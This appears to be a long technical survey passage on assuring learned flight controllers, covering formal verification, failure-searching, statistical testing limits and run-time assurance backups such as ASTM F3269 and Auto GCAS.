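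The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. For the robot problem, one policy was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a second, robust policy was trained on whole sets of uncertain states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary policy and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. Another tool could verify only the robust policy. This is one example, but it gives designers a reason to consider verification before training is finished.

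Lyapunov-type proofs also become difficult with more than a few states. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that its proofs for two-state systems run 40 to 10,000 times faster than with an older solver. For a six-state quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, its method could prove that the quadrotor stays within a region, but not that it returns to the target. For a full quadrotor with twelve states, it gives only an estimate of the region of attraction.

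Verification methods have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that cuts the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves a related property, contraction, which means that nearby flight paths converge. The proof is for a quadrotor with ten states and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it holds throughout a stated region. Some of the simulated flights leave that region and come back, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will return.

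### How much variation do the proofs cover?

For worst-case robustness, the narrowness of the uncertainty set is a more serious limitation than the number of states. None of the twelve closed-loop problems varies the vehicle's mass or the control delay. The quadrotor, for example, always weighs 1.4 kilograms. In a problem with a small wheeled vehicle, the acceleration may differ from its commanded value by up to 0.0001. Most of the uncertainty in these problems is in the starting state.

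*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a six-state quadrotor in wind that can change its horizontal acceleration by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, about 0.03% of gravity. A steady wind at that limit would take more than five minutes to change the drone's speed by one metre per second. The proof also leaves out a small region around the target, where the decrease condition may not hold.

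Simplified equations can hide further differences. One Lyapunov problem in the 2026 network competition replaces a planar quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which makes the whole loop easier to analyse. To apply the result to the original equations, someone would have to prove a limit on how much the network differs from them.

Even the assumed timing of a controller's updates can reverse a verification result. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. A fourth tool modeled the controller as responding continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum misses its target range. Both results are correct for the timing they assume, but at most one applies to a given machine.

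### Can engineers trust the verification software?

In the 2026 network competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and Vibecheck had none. Two other tools had 58 and 94, and another had 955, partly because of a late programming error.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim of safety is harder to check because the tool may have skipped a case. One solution is for the tool to output its full proof, so that a much simpler program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal for the competition.

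Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact while a flight computer rounds them. When an output is very close to a safety limit, two computers running the same network can give different answers. A designer can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter requirement than the aircraft needs.

### Searching for failures

When a system is too complex for a proof, engineers can train a second learner to look for failures. *Worst-Case Analysis of Complex Nonlinear Flight Control Designs Using Deep Q-Learning* (2023) does this for an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Its hover control law includes a speed-protection function meant to keep the aircraft within a speed limit whatever the pilot commands.

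Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the long-term reward of each available action. Here, the learner acted as the pilot and was trained to find sequences of commands that made the system behave badly. It found manoeuvres that broke through the speed protection. Engineers traced these failures to a coupling between the aircraft's motions that the design had neglected, and revised the controller.

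The search's main advantage over a proof is that it used the engineers' detailed simulation without simplifying it. The engineers were using that simulation to develop control laws for a prototype under construction. A single failure was enough to reveal the design error, which the engineers could then correct.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In the elevator example with a gain of 1.2, suppose a program starts at $b = 0.9$ and keeps moving in whichever direction increases the cost. It moves down to $b = 0.5$, where the ten-step cost is 1.56, and stops. It never reaches $b = 2$, where the cost is 84.9.

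Random sampling avoids this problem but can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in one in a million of the conditions being sampled, 100,000 random flights have a 90% chance of missing it. Random sampling can put a statistical limit on how often failures occur, but it can't guarantee that there are none.

Better search methods also regularly find failures that earlier ones missed. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* found performance gaps ranging from 57% larger to six times larger than those found by the strongest competing methods. It also gives a bound on how far the worst case found can be from the true one, but the bound depends on how close the search came to the best possible result, which is normally unknown for a learned search.

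The network competition now tests for this mistake. One set of problems includes counterexamples designed to be hard for standard searches to find, so a tool that reports a property as proved because its search found no violation can lose points.

### When nobody knows which conditions are survivable

Proofs and searches both need an uncertainty set, and the designer may not know whether any controller could be safe throughout it. If the set includes even one condition that no controller can survive, the worst case is a crash for every policy, so worst-case training teaches the policy nothing useful. Training against too strong an adversary has the same problem.

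So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective. They look for the largest part of the uncertainty set in which some policy can always avoid failure, and train that policy at the same time. In their notation, $\Theta$ is the full set and $\Theta'$ is the part to be made safe:

$$\max_{\Theta'\subseteq\Theta}|\Theta'|\quad\text{subject to a policy }\pi\text{ staying safe for every }\theta\in\Theta'.$$

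The training program relies on a difference between successes and failures. If the simulator isn't random, one safe flight under some condition shows that the condition is survivable, at least for the length of the flight. One crash doesn't show that it isn't, because a better policy might have survived. The program therefore keeps a permanent record of conditions that some version of the policy has survived, and trains a classifier to estimate which others are survivable. It chooses training flights from three sources:

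- the original distribution of conditions;
- conditions that the classifier currently considers impossible, in case the improved policy can now handle them;
- conditions that an earlier policy survived but the current one handles badly.

So and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, a driving task, a lunar lander and a fixed-wing aircraft. Their method made over 50% more of the difficult conditions safe than the best existing method did. One task required a hopping robot to recover from landing near a small gap between two platforms. The program eventually spent about a third of its training flights on the gap and solved it, while a competing method kept failing. Without the third source of flights, training became unstable.

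The results are not proofs, and So and colleagues can't prove that training converges under realistic conditions. The method doesn't yet handle random disturbances such as turbulence. The reported safety rates count only conditions that at least one tested method survived, so they are too high if a better policy could survive others. The recorded conditions are also separate points, so a policy could still fail between them.

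A further difficulty for aircraft is that the mathematical formulation gives the policy the true parameters. No fixed gain works if the elevator might be reversed, but a policy that is given $b$ can reverse its commands to match. A condition that is survivable when the policy is given the aircraft's mass or the state of its elevator may therefore not be survivable when the policy has to estimate them in flight.

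The method could still help engineers decide where a proof is worth attempting. If no policy can land the aircraft safely in crosswinds above a certain speed, the manufacturer can prohibit landings in those winds and try to prove safety below the limit. But if no policy can save the aircraft after a particular elevator jam, a rule in the flight manual won't help, and the manufacturer has to change the aircraft.

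## How much testing would show that a learned controller is safe enough?

When engineers can't prove that a controller is safe, they can fly it many times and count the failures. This works for modest requirements. About 3,000 flight hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a controller fails less than once per 1,000 hours. The much stricter limit on catastrophic failures would require about 3 billion failure-free hours. Computers can simulate that many hours, but the count will miss any failure that the simulator can't reproduce.

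### The 3/n rule

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it flies $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If a rate is so high that this chance is below 5%, a failure-free test is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95% upper limit is therefore the rate at which $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

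Applied to the FAA's severity grades, the rule gives:

| Severity | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

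A controller that only just meets its target of one failure per billion hours has a 5% chance of flying 3 billion hours without a failure, so it would probably fail this test. To pass nine times out of ten, a controller needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. A test plan can allow for one failure, but the limit then rises to about $4.7/n$, so the test must run for 4.7 billion hours.

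The rule also assumes that the test hours are a fair sample of service. If one airframe flies all 3,000 hours, the test provides little evidence about airframes with a different centre of gravity or a weaker elevator. To show that fewer than one airframe in 1,000 has a dangerous combination of parameters, engineers would have to test about 3,000 airframes.

### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone can't establish failure rates as low as aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Distinguishing this system from one ten times worse with reasonable confidence would require three failures, which would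 take 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They tried this on data from six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. This shortcut is even less suitable for a learned controller, because engineers fix the controller by retraining it, and the retrained policy may fail in conditions that the old one handled.

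The other shortcut is to install several versions and assume that they fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The maze agents of Ruderman and colleagues failed in the same mazes despite their different networks, which suggests that learned policies have the same problem.

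Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, then after $n$ failure-free hours the chance of flying another $t$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{n}{n+t}.$$

A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without failure. To finish that test believing the controller had an even chance of running for another million hours without failure, an engineer would have to start it believing the controller had an even chance of running for about 999,000. Nearly all the engineer's confidence would come from that earlier belief.

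### Can fast simulation make up the hours?

Butler and Finelli thought testing faster than real time would not help flight control, because flight software processes at least ten inputs a second and real-time systems usually need most of their computer's capacity to keep up. This objection is weaker for a small neural network on modern hardware. A data centre running 10,000 copies of a simulator, each 1,000 times faster than real time, would simulate 3 billion flight hours in 12.5 days.

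The remaining obstacle is error in the simulator. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show how to account for it. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most $\eta$, then

$$q_{\text{real}} \le q_{\text{limit}} + \eta,$$

where $q_{\text{limit}}$ is the upper limit from the simulated flights. More simulation reduces $q_{\text{limit}}$ but has no effect on $\eta$. If the simulator leaves out an effect that crashes the real aircraft once in 10 million hours, the real failure rate is at least 100 times the catastrophic target, however many simulated hours go well.

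A claim of one in a billion requires $\eta$ to be below one in a billion too. Engineers could measure $\eta$ by comparing simulated flights with real ones, but the 3/n rule also applies to the real flights. After 10 million real hours without a failure, they would know only that the real rate is probably below 3 in 10 million. Parallel simulation therefore solves the computing problem, but engineers still need billions of real hours to validate the simulator, unless they can justify a small $\eta$ on physical grounds.

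Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes. If a controller crashes a simulated aircraft once in 10,000 hours, engineers can replay the crash and check whether a real aircraft could behave that way.

### Bayesian approval of a landing controller

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that a controller is reliable enough, based on a prior belief and the test results. Let $r$ be the chance that a controller lands safely. If every value of $r$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), then after $n$ safe landings in $n$ attempts,

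$$P(r > r_0) = 1 - r_0^{\,n+1}.$$

If a controller must land safely at least 99% of the time, the probability that it meets this requirement is about 10% after 10 safe landings in a row and about 87% after 200, even though the observed success rate is 100% both times. It takes 298 safe landings in a row for this probability to reach 95%.

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applied this method to learned controllers in a simplified two-dimensional landing simulator. A landing counts as safe only if the touchdown position, horizontal and vertical speeds and pitch angle are within limits and both landing legs make contact. After each landing, the program updates the probability that the controller's reliability is at least 95%. It approves the controller if this probability reaches 95% and rejects it if the probability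 falls to 5%. It makes no decision before 30 landings and stops at 100.

They trained the controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. These are some of the results:

| Algorithm | Training steps | Safe landings | Probability that reliability is at least 95% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
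| PPO | 2 million | 89.8% | 1.2% | Reject |
| PPO | 4 million | 78.9% | Below 0.01% | Reject |
| PPO | 7 million | 94.1% | 24% | Undecided |
| PPO | 8 million | 87.2% | 0.05% | Reject |
| PPO | 10 million | 95.7% | 57% | Undecided |
| SAC | 1 million | 88.0% | 0.2% | Reject |
| SAC | 2 million | 99.0% | 96% | Approve |

The last PPO controller would have passed a simple comparison of its observed success rate with 95%. The Bayesian calculation was inconclusive because a controller with a true success rate slightly below 95% could easily have produced the same results. The PPO success rate also fell twice during training, so approval of one version is not evidence that the next is safe.

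Jiang and Yang report that the SAC controller passed after 74 landings, but under their stated rule it should have passed after 58 landings without a failure or 92 with one. Checking after every landing also gives a bad controller more chances to pass. A controller just short of 95% reliability would pass about 8% of the time. Jiang and Yang leave measuring the false-approval rate to future work.

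The requirement is also far too low for an aircraft, since 95% reliability allows one unsafe landing in 20. For most of the bad outcomes in EASA's automatic landing rules, the average limit is one in a million. Demonstrating that would take about 3 million landings without a failure.

The prior can matter more than the test. An engineer might believe there is a 50% chance that the controller never fails, and otherwise use the uniform prior. After 10 safe landings in 10, the probability that reliability exceeds 99% would then be about 93%, compared with 10% under the uniform prior alone, and the landings can't show which prior was better.

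### Limits on the mean, CVaR and failure probability

Vincent and colleagues avoid priors. They treat the simulator as a random number generator that produces one cost per flight, and calculate limits that hold with a chosen confidence whatever the distribution of costs. The number of flights needed doesn't depend on how complicated the aircraft is.

The upper limit on the failure probability is the highest value that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. With no failures in 100 flights, the limit is 3.0%, as in the 3/n rule. With two failures, it is 6.2%.

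A limit on the mean cost is harder to obtain, because one very expensive flight that never appeared in the test could raise the mean by any amount. The designer therefore has to supply the highest possible cost, $C_{\max}$. For 95% confidence, the method then takes a fraction

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

of the flights, starting with the cheapest, and replaces their costs with $C_{\max}$. The average of the altered list is the upper limit.

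If an ordinary flight costs 1, a crash costs 1,000 and all 10,000 simulated flights are ordinary, then $\epsilon$ is 1.2% and the limit on the mean is 13. If the designer also uses the fact that only these two costs are possible, the limit on the crash probability is 0.03% and the limit on the mean falls to 1.3.

The limit on CVaR is looser still. For the worst 5% of flights, $\epsilon$ has to be below 5%, which takes about 600 flights. With the same 10,000 ordinary flights, the limit on the CVaR is 246, because the unseen 1.2% could make up almost a quarter of the worst 5%. Making the worst fraction ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many flights. For rare crashes, it is therefore more useful to limit the failure probability directly than to limit the CVaR.

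Vincent and colleagues also give a bound on percentiles, which shows how little we can learn about the worst case from the worst flight in a test. With 95% confidence, the highest cost in 59 flights is at least as high as the 95th percentile. With 1,000 flights, that guarantee rises only to about the 99.7th percentile.

A team that tests several policies and flies the best one must correct for the chance that the winner was just lucky. To be 95% confident in the best of $m$ policies, the team must be $0.95^{1/m}$ confident in each result. Jiang and Yang tested twelve controllers, so each result would need 99.6% confidence. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure from $3/n$ to about $5.5/n$. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. When they chose the best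 of 20 plans without the correction, the limits held less often than the promised 80% of the time.

### Pick-to-Learn

All these tests need flights that played no part in training. This is a minor inconvenience in simulation but expensive with real flight data. In December 2025, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, presented a method that uses the same data for both purposes:

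1. Start with an initial controller and a set of $N$ recorded conditions, such as gust histories.
2. Test the controller on all the conditions not yet used for training.
3. If it fails on any, add the one with the worst failure to the training set, retrain and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when the controller succeeds on every unused condition.

If a controller trained on only a few of the conditions can handle all the rest, it will probably handle new ones too. The limit on its failure probability depends only on the total number of conditions $N$, the number used for training, and the chosen confidence level. With 1,000 conditions, ten of them used for training, the limit is about 2.2% at 95% confidence. The method works with any training algorithm, even one with no guarantees of its own.

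Keeping half of the data for testing can give a tighter limit. If a controller trained on 500 conditions succeeds on the other 500, its failure probability is below 0.6%. But that controller has less data to learn from and may not pass. Pick-to-Learn is therefore most useful when data are scarce, and a separate test is better when a simulator can easily produce new flights.

Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a simulated drone that had to reach a target in gusty wind while avoiding forbidden areas. With 50 recorded gust histories, they could guarantee a success probability above 64% on average, compared with 38% for an established method that plans for the worst model consistent with the data. They also designed controllers for a linear helicopter model whose coefficients varied at random. As the variation grew, a standard robust design eventually failed to stabilise all the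 sampled models, while the Pick-to-Learn controller continued to perform well. A 64% guarantee is far too low for an airworthy drone, but the comparison shows how much a guarantee can depend on the method used to calculate it.

### Importance sampling

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its flights on conditions where nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects for this when calculating the failure probability.

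Suppose an aircraft crashes if an upward gust exceeds five standard deviations, and gusts follow a bell curve. The chance of a crash is about one in 3.5 million per flight. A simulator needs roughly 350 million flights to estimate that chance to within about 10% by ordinary sampling. If the simulator draws gusts from a bell curve centred on five standard deviations instead, half the flights crash. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each crash by how likely its gust is in reality, divided by how likely it is in the altered simulator. For a gust of exactly five standard deviations, that weight is about 4 in a million. This method needs about 570 flights for the same accuracy.

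The designer has to know which conditions cause failures. Suppose the simulator is altered to produce more strong upward gusts, but equally strong downward gusts also cause crashes. The altered simulator will almost never produce the downward gusts, so the estimated crash probability will look precise but be half the correct value. The cross-entropy method chooses the altered distribution automatically by running a batch of flights, fitting a new distribution to the most dangerous ones and repeating. It can still concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another.

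### Adaptive stress testing

A gust history has thousands of steps, so it is hard to find a good altered distribution for all of them. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. The learner chooses the disturbance at each step and receives:

- the logarithm of that disturbance's probability at every step, so that the total favours likely sequences;
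- a large bonus if the flight ends in a failure;
- a penalty for how far the flight was from failing, if it doesn't.

The probability term distinguishes this method from an ordinary search for the worst case, which might return a gust that no aircraft will ever meet. If gusts follow a bell curve, five consecutive gusts of two standard deviations are about twelve times as likely as a single gust of five standard deviations with four calm steps. If both sequences cause a crash, engineers should deal with the moderate gusts first.

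In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead of directly controlling its models of sensors, pilots and aircraft. The method can therefore test software whose internal workings are hidden.

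The search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded to an advisory, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, which is very unusual. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers while the system was still in development.

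The encounters were already likely to be dangerous, and the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make them worse, so the 18% is not a collision rate. The search may also have missed near collisions in the other 82 encounters. A different search method might find some of them. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that, in tests on a simulated driverless car, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used in earlier work, and needed less computing.

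Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and looked for encounters in which the new one failed and the old one didn't. Engineers could use the same comparison to check whether retraining has given a flight controller new weaknesses.

### When the assumed conditions are wrong

All of these results depend on the distribution of conditions used in the test. The limits from Vincent and colleagues hold for any distribution of costs, but the simulator must produce each mass, gust and delay as often as it occurs in service. Pick-to-Learn assumes that future conditions come from the same source as the recorded ones. Importance sampling uses the assumed probabilities as weights, and adaptive stress testing uses them to determine which failures are likely. Jiang and Yang warn that their approvals apply only to the operating conditions assumed in the test.

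Small errors in the assumed distribution can greatly change the estimated probability of rare failures. If real gusts in the importance-sampling example have a spread 20% wider than assumed, the crash probability is more than 50 times higher than estimated. Engineers could detect a 20% error in the spread with a few hundred measurements. But they can't easily check whether the bell curve is still accurate beyond five standard deviations, where it predicts only one gust in 3.5 million.

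One partial remedy, as with CVaR, is to assume that no condition is more than $c$ times as common in service as in the test. The real failure probability is then at most $c$ times the simulated one. With $c = 20$, engineers need 20 times as many failure-free flights to support the same claim.

Engineers can also hold one condition at its most adverse value while the others vary, as the automatic landing rules require. This way, they don't need to know how often that value occurs. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 simulated landings without a failure at each adverse value. Ten conditions with two extremes each would require 6 million landings, or about twice as many to be 95% confident in all twenty results together.

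Simulator error is likely to be largest at these extremes, where engineers have the least flight data, so real test flights are especially useful there. A few dozen flights are too few to establish a failure rate of one in 100,000, but they can show whether the aircraft moves as the simulator predicts.

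## Can a backup controller supply the guarantee instead?

Engineers can't yet prove that a neural network will fly an aircraft safely across a realistic uncertainty set, and they can't test one for billions of hours. Run-time assurance lets them use the network anyway, by having a monitor switch to a simpler, trusted controller while that controller can still save the aircraft. The worst-case guarantee then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, not on the network.

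A backup controller can supply the guarantee if a safe manoeuvre always exists and there is time to fly it. Guidance usually meets both conditions, but the innermost control loop may not.

### How the switch works

A run-time assurance system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor estimates the aircraft's state from sensor data that it has checked for errors.
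3. It calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over at the next opportunity.
4. If so, the learned controller's command goes to the aircraft. If not, the switch connects the backup.
5. When the aircraft is well clear of danger, the monitor may return control to the learned controller.

The guarantee holds only if the backup can recover from any state on the switching boundary, for every aircraft in the uncertainty set. The boundary must also leave enough margin for anything the learned controller might do before the backup takes over.

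Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at a vertical speed $v$. The backup is an automatic pull-up, which starts after a delay $\tau$ and accelerates the aircraft upwards at $a$. To stop descending, the aircraft needs a height of

$$H = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, $H$ is 87.5 metres. If ice or extra weight could reduce the acceleration to 15, $H$ rises to 108 metres. If the learned controller could also push the nose down during the delay and accelerate the descent by 10 metres per second squared, $H$ rises to 127 metres, which is the figure the monitor has to use.

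### Leaving the average to the learned controller

With this protection in place, training can simply maximise average performance, because the backup enforces the limits on severe outcomes in the constrained objective described earlier.

The learned controller still has to be reasonably good, because no backup is perfect. Suppose the learned controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours. To keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours, the backup may fail in at most one rescue in a million. If the learned controller needs rescuing every ten hours, the limit is one rescue in 100 million.

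Engineers would need about 3 million simulated rescues without a failure to support the figure of one in a million, which is much easier to achieve than 3 billion flight hours. But those rescues have to reflect the conditions in which the learned controller needs rescuing. Ice that causes the network to make errors, for instance, may also weaken the elevator that the backup relies on.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

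In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea of a backup controller to the 1998 "Simplex" architecture, which protects a high-performance controller with a more dependable one. The standards organisation ASTM International turned the idea into an industry standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021 (*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*). The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft, though parts may suit crewed ones.

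Designers who follow it set two limits. The outer limit is one the aircraft must never cross, and the inner one triggers the backup. They then work out where the system can protect the aircraft. If $D_{\text{backup}}$ is the set of conditions in which at least one backup works and $D_{\text{monitor}}$ is the set in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, the learned controller may operate only in

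$$D = D_{\text{backup}} \cap D_{\text{monitor}}.$$

For example, if a pull-up works only above a certain airspeed and the monitor has terrain data for only one region, the learned controller may fly only above that speed and in that region.

The monitor, switch and backup need the same design assurance level that the learned function would have needed, which is level A if its failure could be catastrophic. The backup can perform worse than the learned controller, but it must be safe wherever the learned controller operates. Using a backup moves the most rigorous work to simpler software, where the clearance methods for conventional control laws apply. Engineers can also retrain the network after certification with less re-approval, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its weights. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

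What counts as a safe backup depends on the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over people. They also describe an autopilot for light aircraft that learns in flight, with a conventional backup and a pilot who can take over from either. An airliner can't end its flight early as the drone does, so its backup has to keep it flying until someone can land it.

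### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force already uses a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to protect F-16s from pilot error. It monitors the aircraft's path over the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM uses it as an example in which the pilot is the "unassured" function, since even a licensed pilot can lose consciousness or become disoriented.

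Between 1992 and 2004, F-16 pilots flew 34 aircraft into the ground, and 24 people died, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS in September 2014. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says it can prevent 98% of such deaths. In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. These are strong results, but a count of saves doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

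Auto GCAS also shows how designers can limit false alarms. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so it waits as long as it can. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, in an early save, the system recovered an aircraft from a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second".

Auto GCAS protects against a bad flight path but not against a faulty inner loop, because its pull-up relies on the F-16's ordinary flight control system. This is an important limit on its use as a precedent for learned control.

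### Proving which commands are safe

A monitor can also check each command before the aircraft carries it out. Researchers often call this kind of filter a shield. Fulton and Platzer built one from a computer-checked proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). They modelled one car following another and proved which choices of braking, accelerating or holding speed could never lead to a collision. One monitor restricted the learner to those choices, and another checked whether the cars were moving as the model predicted.

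They then tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting positions. In some tests, they disturbed the simulation by shifting the distance between the cars with a probability of 5%, which the model didn't allow for. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Simulation | Limits on actions | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
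| Matches the model | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shield's limits prevented every crash when the model was right, but they didn't make the policy useful, because it still lost the leading car 96% of the time.

When the second monitor detects that the model is wrong, the program removes the limits and lets the learner try any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the proof no longer applies, so an unverified action might be better. With a 50% chance of a disturbance, 41 starting positions led to a crash. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes correctly reduced the number to 34.

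If a damaged wing makes the model wrong, the designer wants a trusted backup controller to take over. But a backup proved safe with the same model loses its guarantee too. The backup's proof therefore has to cover a wider uncertainty set than the one assumed for the learned controller in normal flight.

### Calculating which states are recoverable

Reachability analysis can find the switching boundary by modeling flight as a game between the controller and an adversarial disturbance. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can prevent a crash whatever the disturbance does. The learned controller can take any action inside this set, and at the edge the system switches to the crash-preventing action computed from the game.

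In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used this to let a real quadrotor learn to fly up and down without hitting the floor or ceiling. They assumed the model's error in vertical acceleration was at most 1.5 metres per second squared. The untrained policy began by letting the drone fall. The supervisor applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor, then kept intervening as the policy learned. The drone never crashed, and after about a minute it was roughly following its target path.

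In another experiment, the team updated the error limit from flight data. After ten seconds, the estimated limit was too low, so the new safe set was too large. A second check detected that the measured errors were approaching the limit and kept the drone away from the floor until more data corrected the estimate.

In the most revealing test, a fan on the ground disturbed the drone in a way that the model didn't include. The assumed error limit of 2 metres per second squared had comfortably covered the model's errors until then. Without the check on the model, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the supervisor was working as designed. With the check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air.

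The calculation used only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, while a conventional controller kept the drone level. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that computing time grows quickly with the number of variables, although some systems can be split into smaller parts.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Control barrier functions are a gentler alternative to switching. A barrier function measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of its safe set, and a filter uses this measure to limit how quickly that margin can shrink. If the learned command would shrink it too fast, the filter substitutes the closest command that doesn't.

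In the elevator example, where $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + b\,u(t)$, an error above 2.5 is too large for the weakest elevator if the command $u$ must be between −1 and 1. The margin is therefore $m(x) = 2.5 - |x|$. A designer might let each step use up at most half of it:

$$\min_u\,|u-u_{\text{learned}}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x(t+1)) \ge 0.5\,m(x(t))\ \text{ for every } b.$$

At an error of 0.5, the filter passes any command from −1 to 0.45 unchanged. At an error of 2, the margin is 0.5, so the next error may be at most 2.25. If the learned controller commands 0.8, which would increase the error, the filter changes it to −0.3. A backup that took over completely would command −1.

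The smaller change preserves more of the learned controller's behaviour, but it doesn't restore the margin. If the learned controller keeps pushing the wrong way, the aircraft drifts towards the edge of the safe region, where only full opposite elevator is safe and a small error in the model could lose the aircraft. Finding a valid barrier function for a real aircraft is also difficult, for much the same reasons as finding a Lyapunov function.

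### A statistical shield for an F-16

A shield can also learn from data how wrong its predictions tend to be. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, February 2026) tested such a shield on a simulated F-16. The learned policy controlled only the throttle. The simulation tracked airspeed and engine power and held everything else at its value for steady, level flight.

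The requirement was to keep the airspeed within 5% of its target for the last ten seconds of a one-minute flight. The shield predicts the airspeed up to six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead with a linear formula and adds an allowance for error. It then looks for a throttle setting that meets the requirement throughout the predicted range. If there is none, it picks the setting that comes closest.

Beirami and Islam compared this shield with the policy alone and with a simpler shield that only limited how fast the throttle could move. They trained the policy once and then tested it under increasing stress. The strongest test combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, noise, delay and a sudden change of target, and tightened the requirement to 2% over the last five seconds. Each figure comes from 20 flights:

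| Test | Policy alone | Simple shield | Statistical shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 90% | 95% | 100% |
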